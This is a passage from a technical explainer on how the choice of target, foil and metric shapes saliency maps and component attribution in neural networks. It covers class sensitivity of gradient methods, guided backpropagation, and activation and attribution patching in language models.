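Prabhushankar and colleagues also used a network with a single output, a score for image quality, and asked why it was 0.58 rather than 0.75 or 1. The loss was the squared error (P − Q)², where P is the predicted score and Q is the alternative. Its gradient is 2(P − Q) times the gradient of the score, so for a single prediction, changing Q can only rescale the map or reverse its signs. The network scored images in patches, which may have affected the combined map. But the maps were not normalised, so the larger highlighted area for Q = 1 may partly reflect the larger difference between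 P and Q.

In language models, foils that differ from the target in the same way tend to give similar maps. Yin and Neubig compared the maps for 10,000 foils and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine pronouns. The target "black" had one group of colours and another of nationalities and regions, such as "Chinese" and "European". The foil therefore determines whether asking why the model chose "black" is a question about colour or about ethnicity.

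A foil can also be a set of tokens. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that rate clinical risk as HIGH or LOW. Its target is the log-odds of the two answers, computed from the total probability of all variants of each word. The gradient is the probability-weighted mean of the HIGH tokens' logit gradients minus the same mean for the LOW tokens. This reduces to the gradient of the ordinary logit difference when each set has one token, and to the gradient of a single token's log-odds when one set has one token and the other has the rest of the vocabulary. The logit difference and the single-token log-odds therefore differ only in how many alternatives they include.

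When a model makes a mistake, the correct answer seems the natural foil, but it can be hard to identify as a single token. For *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small language models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and tool use. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct course. They required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

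Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions. The share was 17.0% for the tool-use tasks and 40.7% for the mathematics problems, the lowest and highest in the range. The conditions are strict, and Tan and colleagues note that one could relax them by accepting a replacement from which the model fails to recover. Even when a failure had a suitable pair of tokens, they found the maps informative only in some cases. A long answer may also go wrong in a way that no single choice of token captures.

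## Saliency maps that barely change with the target class

The saliency maps for "cat" and "dog" show gradients of different quantities, so we expect them to differ. *Class sensitivity* is how much a map changes when the target class changes and the input and network stay the same. For some methods it is close to zero. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Rudin writes in the caption that saliency explains nothing "except where the network is looking". She also says that demonstrating a method with only the correct class is misleading, since a sensible map for "husky" is no evidence for "husky" if the map for "flute" looks the same.

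Similar maps for two breeds of dog might be correct, but a husky and a flute have too little in common for their maps to look alike. However, we can't tell from a single photograph how often maps for unrelated classes look alike, or which methods have this problem.

### Measurements of class sensitivity

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the plain gradient, DeconvNet, and a hybrid of the two that closely resembles guided backpropagation in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They ran AlexNet, an early image classifier, on a photograph of a house. For use in the backward pass, they stored which ReLUs were active and which position in each max-pooling window had the largest value, the only one that max pooling keeps. They then started the backward pass from the most active neuron of a layer, from another neuron chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The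 resulting pictures barely differed, even with the plain gradient, especially for the last layer before the softmax.

Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the stored information determines the picture much more than the chosen neuron does. In their view, the plain gradient highlights whatever foreground object is in the image, regardless of the target. Their segmentation test supports this. They used plain-gradient maps from AlexNet to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs, and scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the total area the two covered. The average score was 57.1%, compared with 46.3% when a fixed blob replaced the map. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among AlexNet's 1,000 classes, so for many photographs the target class could not have been the object's own category.

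Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, concluded instead that the plain gradient is class-sensitive, while guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are class-insensitive. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they chose two class logits at random, computed a saliency map for each and measured the Euclidean distance between the maps. In VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. They cite Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) as having already observed this, but that paper reports that the plain gradient map also barely changes with the class.

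Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain-gradient map changed considerably, while the other two maps stayed almost the same. This is a less direct test of class sensitivity, because the alteration also changed which ReLUs were active.

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and computed maps for the classes that VGG-16 rated most and least likely for each photograph. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two maps. This is 1 if both maps rank the locations in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

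| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Close to 1 |
| Excitation backpropagation | Close to 1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | Closest to 0 |
| Plain gradient, summed over channels | Negative |
| Gradient times activation | Negative |
| Grad-CAM | Negative |

Excitation backpropagation divides a fixed amount of relevance among the units of each layer. Its contrastive version subtracts a map of the evidence against the class. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes comparing the maps for the most and least likely classes as a general measure of class sensitivity, on the grounds that a network usually distinguishes the two classes by different features.

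Two other papers broadly agree with Nie and colleagues. Nielsen and colleagues compared seven methods on one image and found that only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were sensitive to the class. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) found that most methods with modified backpropagation rules were insensitive to the class.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and four of its variants. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they computed maps for the two most likely classes, selected the top 5% of pixels in each map, and measured the share of these pixels that the two maps had in common. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet, and a value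 below 0.05 is a pass. CASE is Williamson and colleagues' own method.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

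The five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, and five of those passes were on DenseNet. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. Because the test is one-sided, a p-value of 1 means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%, but it does not measure how far above.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether the maps keep their signs. In the cat, dog and car classifier, the cat logit's gradient is (3, 1, 2) and the dog logit's is (3, −1, 2). They differ only in the sign of v's score, so a method that discards signs gives both classes the same map. The table below compares pairs of maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for exact opposites. Centring the logits removes the common component.

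| Maps compared | Signed values | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, raw logits | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Cat and car, raw logits | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Cat and dog, centred logits | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Cat and car, centred logits | −0.80 | 0.80 |

The similarity of two maps from the same classifier can therefore range from −0.80 to 1.00, depending on the classes, the target and the treatment of signs. Rebuffi and colleagues found negative correlations using methods that add up signed values. They think the network has learned to treat evidence for the most likely class as evidence against the least likely one. If absolute values were used instead, such maps could look almost the same.

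The target can even determine the result completely. In a two-class classifier, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of one is always the negative of the other. Whatever the network has learned, the signed probability maps then have a correlation of −1 and the absolute maps a correlation of 1.

The result can also depend on whether maps are compared by eye or by l2 distance. Plain-gradient maps are noisy, and two of them can look like the same fuzzy cloud around an object even though their values at individual pixels differ enough to make the l2 distance large. This may explain part of why Mahendran and Vedaldi disagree with Nie and colleagues, but not all of it, because Nie and colleagues also saw clear changes by eye in their plain-gradient maps. The two groups used different networks and mostly different photographs.

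A large l2 distance is also weak evidence that a map shows what matters for a class. Nie and colleagues repeated their measurement on a VGG-16 with random weights, and the plain gradient again had a much larger average distance than the other methods. A random network has learned nothing about any class, but its plain gradients are close to random noise, and two unrelated noise patterns are far apart. A large distance shows that the map depends on the chosen output, but that dependence may have nothing to do with evidence for the class.

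The overlap between maps also depends on which classes are compared. Grad-CAM maps were negatively correlated when Rebuffi and colleagues compared the most and least likely classes, but they overlapped heavily on three of four networks when Williamson and colleagues compared the two most likely classes, which are often similar. If the top two classes are "beagle" and "English foxhound", the same ears and muzzle may raise both logits, and accurate maps should then overlap. Williamson and colleagues agree that maps for unrelated classes should differ more than maps for related ones, but they pool all the pairs in their test. One could check whether a particular overlap is accurate by removing the shared region and seeing whether both logits fall.

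The 50% threshold also makes the test lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share about 5% of their pixels, so a method with a median overlap of 45% could pass with nine times the overlap expected by chance. Passing therefore does not show that the maps for two classes differ strongly. The maps of a method that fails may still be correct.

Guided backpropagation maps barely changed with the target class, both when Nie and colleagues chose classes at random and when Rebuffi and colleagues chose opposite ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the same with their hybrid method.

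### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Guided backpropagation adds a rule that blocks negative signals during the backward pass. Nie and colleagues call this rule the *backward ReLU* and prove that, in a simple random network, it makes the saliency map resemble the input image regardless of the class selected.

Their network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. The convolutional layer compares each small patch y_j of the image with N filters w_i. If V_ijk is the output weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k, the logit of class k is

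z_k = Σ_j Σ_i V_ijk · max(w_i·y_j, 0).

All the weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The plain gradient with respect to patch j adds up V_ijk·w_i over the filters with w_i·y_j > 0. Guided backpropagation replaces V_ijk with max(V_ijk, 0) and adds up the same filters. The proof then has four steps:

1. If there are many filters, dividing the sum by N gives approximately the expected value of max(V_ijk, 0)·w_i, with w_i counted as zero for inactive filters.
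2. The output weights are independent of the filters, so this expected value is the product of two separate averages. The average of max(V_ijk, 0) is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, for every class.
3. The other average is over filters that respond positively to the patch. Their components at right angles to y_j are as often positive as negative, so they cancel. Along y_j only positive components remain, which leaves c/√(2π) times y_j/‖y_j‖, the patch rescaled to length 1.
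4. Each patch therefore sends back a copy of itself, multiplied by c²/(2π). Placing the overlapping copies in their original positions gives a picture approximately proportional to the image.

The class k does not appear in the result. Different classes have positive weights to different filters, but any large random half of the active filters averages to the same patch. For the plain gradient, the average in step 2 is zero because positive and negative weights cancel, so only random fluctuations remain. Nie and colleagues show that these look like noise.

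The last step assumes that all patches have about the same length, which is rarely true of photographs. A dim patch and a bright patch with the same pattern would send back equally strong copies, so the method recovers edges and textures better than brightness. But this does not make the map depend more on the class.

Small patches matter because the number of filters needed grows with the number of values in a patch. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. Far more hidden units are needed if each one takes the whole image as input. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units recovered a small image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

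DeconvNet applies the backward ReLU but does not use information about which units were active in the forward pass. In the simple random network, it averages over all filters instead of just the active ones, and produces noise. With max pooling, DeconvNet also recovers the image, because the largest activation in a window usually comes from an active unit and the backward signal therefore goes mainly to active filters. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognisable picture.

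### Trained networks and shared layers

The theorem does not cover trained networks, because their weights are not independent random numbers. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation still partly recovers the image in trained networks. Trained convolutional filters respond mainly to edges and other patterns, so blank patches drop out and the map looks like a cleaned-up drawing. To explain why this drawing is the same for every class, they compare the weights into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. They find nearly identical histograms and infer that all the units in the layer send back almost the same picture.

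This inference has a gap. Two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply them to different features, in which case their ordinary gradients would differ. With the backward ReLU, averaging over many positive weights may hide this difference, as happens in the random network, but equal histograms do not prove that it does.

An experiment supports their conclusion better. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The guided backpropagation map became cleaner as they loaded the weights of more convolutional layers, but it hardly changed when they also loaded those of the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores. If making these layers random changes the map so little, selecting another of their outputs should not change it much either. The trained VGG-16 still distinguishes the classes in its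 predictions, so a map that barely changes with the class does not show that the network has no class-specific information.

Sharing between classes also affects methods without a backward ReLU. For a given input, all the class scores depend on the same active ReLUs and earlier weights, and only the final weights differ. Rebuffi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of different layers and found that accuracy rose with depth. The early layers mostly respond to edges and textures that occur in many classes.

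Grad-CAM makes this worse at early layers because it averages gradients across locations, so every location gets the same weights. If a feature map responds to both a cat and a dog, no single weight can highlight one without the other. Methods that keep each location's gradient can still separate them. Rebuffi and colleagues measured the effect with the Pointing Game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the named object. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM reached 90.3% at its best layer, but at most other layers it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture, which scored 69.6%.

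ResNet-50 averages each feature map from its last convolutional layer before computing the logits. As Rebuffi and colleagues point out, the gradient at that layer is therefore the same at every location. Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it, so averaging cannot explain Grad-CAM's high overlap there. LayerCAM, which weights each location separately, also failed Williamson and colleagues' test on ResNet and VGG.

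The maps may also look similar because of the common component, which appears in the logit maps of all the classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi, Nie and colleagues, and Williamson and colleagues all used single class scores as targets and did not repeat their tests with probabilities or logit differences, so it is unclear how much of the similarity would disappear with a different target. Multiplying the gradient by the input can also make the maps similar, because the attribution is zero for every class wherever the input is zero, and large input values tend to produce large attributions.

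Whether a method passes Williamson and colleagues' test also depends on the layer. DenseNet was the only network on which all the methods passed when applied to the final convolutional layer. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM failed, while Score-CAM and CASE still passed. They attribute the success on the convolutional layer to its sparse activity, since fewer than 20 of its channels were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks.

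That comparison is uneven because the maps from DenseNet-201's final convolutional layer omit most of the evidence that the classifier uses. Each convolutional layer adds only 32 channels to those from earlier layers, so the final one supplies 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. Its maps may be more class-sensitive because they describe a small and specialised part of the network. Retraining DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from five random starting points gave similar results, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation.

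### An extra training step

Rebuffi and colleagues propose *meta-saliency*, which can be added to any of these methods. It updates the network's weights with one small training step on the image, using a chosen class as the label, and then computes the saliency map from the updated network. For the least likely class, this step trains the network towards a label that does not fit the image, which should disrupt the map.

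The procedure follows from replacing the loss ℓ(θ), where θ stands for the weights, with the loss after a training step:

ℓ(θ − ε∇ℓ(θ)) ≈ ℓ(θ) − ε‖∇ℓ(θ)‖².

The gradient of the right-hand side is ∇ℓ − 2εH∇ℓ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Finding H takes a lot of computation, but for small ε this expression is approximately the ordinary gradient at the updated weights θ′ = θ − 2ε∇ℓ(θ). Meta-saliency therefore requires only one more forward and backward pass.

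With ε = 0.001, the extra step brought the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes closer to zero for nearly all the methods. In one example, VGG-16's most likely class was "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and its least likely was "black widow spider". Without the extra step, the two maps were strongly correlated, positively for one method and negatively for another. Adding the step made the spider map look more random.

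Rebuffi and colleagues count a correlation near zero as ideal, because the spider is not in the picture and they think its map should therefore be uninformative. This is reasonable if the map is meant to locate objects. But if it is meant to show what influences the spider's score, a negative correlation may be correct, since the corgi's features may lower that score. Making the map random would then discard accurate information. The map also describes the updated network, which differs slightly from the one that made the prediction.

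### Projecting away from other classes

CASE changes the gradient instead of the weights. It selects the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class on validation images, and averages the gradients of their scores with respect to a layer's activations. If γ is the target's gradient and γ̄ is this average, CASE uses

γ⊥ = γ − (γ·γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄.

This removes the part of γ that points in the same direction as γ̄. CASE multiplies the rest, which is at right angles to γ̄, by the activations to produce the map. If γ and γ̄ were exactly parallel, nothing would remain, but Williamson and colleagues found nothing close to this among 4,774 maps. Using 1, 5 or 10 contrast classes instead of three made little difference.

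CASE's projection is similar to a logit difference but does not fully remove the common component. In the three-class example, with "dog" as the only contrast class, γ = (3, 1, 2) and γ̄ = (3, −1, 2). The projection subtracts 12/14 of the dog gradient and leaves (0.43, 1.86, 0.29), whereas the logit difference gives (0, 2, 0). Input u still has a positive score although it affects no probability. In the altered classifier with the same predictions, where the two gradients are (0, 0, 5) and (0, −2, 5), the projection leaves (0, 1.72, 0.69). CASE can therefore give different maps for two networks with identical predictions. The logit-difference maps in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* avoid this problem.

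CASE does well in the overlap test partly because of how it is constructed. The second most likely class for an image will often be one that the network confuses with the first, so CASE removes shared directions from the maps that the test compares. In the example, swapping the two classes changes the projected gradient to (0.43, −1.86, 0.29), which reverses the sign of the dominant score. Williamson and colleagues compared CASE only with methods that do not contrast classes, so their results do not show whether it is better than ordinary Grad-CAM with a probability or logit difference as the target.

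To find out whether class sensitivity comes at a cost, they removed the top 5% of pixels from each map and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall suggests that the map found more influential pixels. These are the average falls in percentage points for CASE and three of the other methods:

| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
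| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 19.2 | 16.9 | 20.6 |
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| ResNet | 14.1 | 13.6 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| VGG | 13.2 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 14.7 |

On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM did statistically significantly better than CASE. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++, but the results table shows a fall of only 10.2 points for that method, significantly less than for CASE. On the other three networks, no method was significantly better than CASE, and on ConvNeXt CASE was significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM. CASE's measured disadvantage is therefore about two percentage points on one of the four networks.

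Williamson and colleagues suggest that pixels supporting several classes may matter more for the network's confidence than pixels that separate similar classes. This is plausible if removing the shared pixels makes unrelated classes more likely. For example, removing a dog's head from an image may lower the probabilities of both beagle and foxhound, even though the head does little to distinguish the two breeds.

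### Randomising the weights instead of changing the class

Class sensitivity is easy to confuse with sensitivity to the network's trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested the latter by keeping the input and target class fixed and replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on what the network learned in those layers. Guided backpropagation did badly on this test too. Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the test for two other methods, gradient times activation and one of their own, and found that the maps looked random once the randomisation reached the middle layers of VGG-16.

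Guided backpropagation fails both tests because its map depends little on the layers that compute the class scores. But a method can pass one test and fail the other. The gradient of the sum of all the logits changes when the weights change, but it does not single out a class, so using it as the map for every class would give no class sensitivity. The plain gradient changes with the selected output even in a random network that has learned nothing, so class sensitivity alone is not evidence that a map reflects what a network learned in training.

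## How the metric changes which internal components look important

Component attribution scores a network's internal parts. In a language model, these are usually attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Researchers use the scores to work out which parts carry out a task, so changing the metric can change their account of how the model works.

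### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
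3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.

The patching effect is the metric's value in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run. For the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda divide this by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 1 means full recovery. If the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the normalized effect is 2/8 = 0.25.

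Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call copying a clean activation into the corrupted run *denoising*, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run *noising*. The two methods can give different results for the same component. If a later part of the network works only when components A and B are both intact, restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect, but corrupting A alone in the clean run does.

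Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized language model, has 1,024 attention heads. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. Let M be the metric, a the component's activation in the run we patch into, and a′ the replacement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the estimate as the activation difference times the gradient of the metric:

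M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇_a M.

Attribution patching is gradient times input with the activation difference between two prompts in place of the input. The activation difference is the same for every metric, so the metric affects only the gradient. For a single pair of prompts, a token's probability and log-probability rank the components identically because their gradients differ only by a positive factor. The logit and the logit difference can each rank them differently.

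### What each metric responds to

A common test sentence for *indirect object identification* (IOI) is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and before patching the logits are 1 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 2 for "the", so the probability of "Mary" is 0.155. The table gives the effects of five patches. The KL column gives the divergence between the predictions before and after each patch.

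| Effect of the patch | Mary logit | Mary minus John | Mary log-probability | Mary probability | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every logit | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | John or the |
| Adds 2 to Mary and John | +2 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.09 | 0.39 | John |
| Subtracts 2 from John | 0 | +2 | +0.45 | +0.09 | 0.39 | the |
| Adds 2 to Mary | +2 | +2 | +1.31 | +0.42 | 0.38 | Mary |
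| Subtracts 2 from Mary | −2 | −2 | −1.86 | −0.13 | 0.17 | John or the |

The raw logit gives a score of 2 to a patch that changes no prediction. The other metrics avoid this, but only the logit difference also gives zero to a patch that raises the logits of both names equally. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason. A head that promotes names in general helps the model complete the sentence but not choose between Mary and John. Someone studying how the model predicts that a name comes next would need a different metric, because they would want to keep that head.

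Probability and log-probability give the same score to raising both names as to lowering "John", although a network might use quite different mechanisms for each. KL divergence gives almost the same value to three different patches because it measures how far the predictions moved, not in which direction.

Accuracy, which here measures only whether "Mary" is the top token, changes for just one of the five patches. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such metrics can make whichever component crosses the threshold seem responsible for the whole effect. If "Mary" trails by 3 and three heads can each add 1.1, restoring any one of them alone doesn't change accuracy, but restoring the third after the other two makes "Mary" the top token. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy is better suited to checking a finished circuit, the set of components that together perform a task.

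The logit difference can make a patch that damages the model look helpful, because the wrong answer usually has the higher logit in a corrupted run. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is −5 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run. A patch that makes all the logits equal brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery, even though the model now gives "Paris" no higher probability than any other token. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

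Their summary table also lists the raw logit as unaffected by a general boost to names. This is a mistake, as the second row above shows, and they themselves warn in the text that the logit can pick up components that raise many logits.

### The same change in a logit at different probabilities

If a patch adds 2 to the answer's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, the odds of the answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, but the change in its probability depends on the starting probability. The table also shows the change that attribution patching would estimate from the gradient before the patch.

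| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Gradient estimate | Change in log-probability | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.085 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The logit difference rises by exactly 2 in every row, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it the more natural unit for this reason. A transformer's components add their outputs to a running total, and the logits are a nearly linear function of that total. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore scores 1 whatever the other components do, whereas its effect on the probability depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that the argument fails where a component's output itself depends on the logit difference so far.

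In an experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", a different layer looks important under each metric. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference coincides with a jump in the probability, while the log-probability saturates soon afterwards. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 and is otherwise flat.

The nonlinearity of probabilities can be useful when the question is about behaviour. A rise from 0.30 to 0.76 changes what the model is likely to write, while a rise from 0.002 to 0.015 hardly changes it, so the two effects should get different scores. Equal scores make more sense when the question is how much a component contributes to the computation.

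### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models retrieve facts mainly in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the evidence for the last-token part of this claim depends on the metric. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. At each token position, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time.

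Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts in two ways. Token replacement swaps the subject for a similar one, for example replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the subject's embeddings. For each metric, they summed the patching effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
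|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio of 4.33 means that the last subject token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens. It does not measure the size of the effect at any one layer or how much of the fact the patch recovered. Units cancel in a ratio, so the different scales of the two metrics cannot explain why their ratios differ. With Gaussian noise, the metric also determines which position has the larger total effect.

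The softmax probably explains some of this. If the answer's probability is 0.01, adding 1 to its logit raises the probability by 0.017, and adding 2 raises it by 0.059, about 3.6 times as much. So when the answer is unlikely, the strongest components stand out more in probability than in logits. But the logit difference also includes changes to the foil's logit, so the two metrics could disagree even if probability were linear in the answer's logit. Zhang and Nanda do not separate the two causes.

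The last subject token clearly matters under both metrics, but whether it matters much more than the tokens before it depends on the metric. It also depends on the corruption method, since switching from token replacement to noise lowered the ratio for probability from 4.33 to 1.74.

### Components that lower the answer

Some attention heads consistently make the correct answer less likely. Earlier research on the IOI task had identified two such heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer.head). Zhang and Nanda looked for them by corrupting 500 prompts. They replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the correct answer. They counted a head as detected if its average effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

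The probability metric failed to detect head 11.10, a harmful head. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head had to lower the probability of "Mary" by at least 0.027 to fall two standard deviations below the mean. But that probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and it cannot fall below zero. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, about three quarters of the average, and still missed the threshold. The logit difference and KL divergence each detected both harmful heads.

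Two other corruptions support this explanation. Gaussian noise left "Mary" with an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average was 0.0005 and the probability metric detected neither head, though the logit difference still detected them.

The argument applies when the metric is probability, the patching is denoising, and heads are selected by a fixed threshold. Log-probability has no floor at zero, so a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 would lower it by a substantial 1.3. Noising also avoids the floor when the clean run gives the answer a high probability, although the probability may then have little room to rise when a harmful head is removed. The floor does not hide the sign of an effect, so ranking the heads by how much they lower the probability might still have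 put 11.10 near the top, even though a fixed threshold missed it.

Changing the metric was not enough to find all three of the circuit's "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. With the second "John" corrupted, Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of them using either probability or the logit difference. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, they found all three with almost every combination of metric and corruption method.

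### KL divergence has no gradient at the clean run

KL divergence detects harmful heads because any departure from the clean predictions increases it. But its gradient is zero at the clean run, because it weights each token's logit gradient by the difference between the token's current and clean probabilities. Attribution patching from the clean run therefore gives every component a score of zero, no matter how much damage removing it would do.

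With the three-token example as the clean run, raising the logit of "Mary" by 2 produces a divergence of 0.38, and lowering it by 2 produces 0.17. The gradient estimate is zero for both. The second derivative, p(1 − p), gives an estimate of ½ × 2² × 0.155 × 0.845 = 0.26 for both, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

One way around the problem is to take the gradient at the corrupted run, where the predictions differ from the clean ones. Another is to average gradients along a path between the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does. Zhang and Wang describe two versions. EAP-IG moves all the activations from clean to corrupted together, so a few backward passes cover the whole model, but the scores include interactions between components. Moving one head at a time recovers each head's own effect, apart from the error from using a limited number of steps. With ten steps, this would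 take 10,240 backward passes per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 25 days of GPU time per task.

A third option is to add the second-order term. Zhang and Wang compute this term with a Hessian-vector product, which needs only one more backward pass and avoids building the full Hessian. They tested it mainly on log-probabilities, where it corrects the first-order estimate. For the KL divergence at the clean run, the first-order term is zero, so the second-order term would be the whole estimate.

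### KL divergence and logit difference in circuit discovery

The zero gradient does not affect methods that perform each intervention. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from a model's output and tries removing each connection between components by replacing the activation passing along it with one from a corrupted prompt. ACDC makes the removal permanent if it raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a set threshold. For a task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

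Conmy and colleagues also tried replacing the KL divergence with the metric that earlier researchers had used for each task, and neither choice was best on every task. On IOI, ACDC matched the known circuit less well with the earlier metric, the logit difference, than with the KL divergence. On completing a Python function's documentation, ACDC did well with the task's own metric.

Harmful heads, which lower the logit difference, may explain the IOI result. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, removing one head lowers it to 3, and removing another raises it to 5. A search that selects for a high logit difference will drop the second head and produce a circuit that outperforms the full model on this metric. A search based on KL divergence favors keeping both heads, since removing either changes the predictions. The drawback, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is that KL divergence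 also responds to many changes unrelated to the task.

The test is imperfect because it measures agreement with circuits that people found by hand, and those people also had to choose metrics and corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues found that the results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted activations. On two small artificial models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros.

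### Approximation error by metric

An attribution patching score can be wrong because the gradient estimates the patch's effect on the metric badly, or because the metric is unsuitable for the question. Activation patching corrects only the first problem, because it measures the effect directly. For example, when a probability rises by 0.013 and the gradient predicts 0.004, activation patching gives 0.013. But if a patch adds 2 to every logit, the gradient estimates are already exact, at 2 for the raw logit and 0 for the logit difference, and activation patching would give the same scores.

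Zhang and Wang measured the approximation error for five metrics, comparing each estimate with the true effect on the same metric. They tested 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model.

| Metric | Error of attribution patching | 95% interval | Error after second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 33.3% | 27.9–38.7% | 9.4% |
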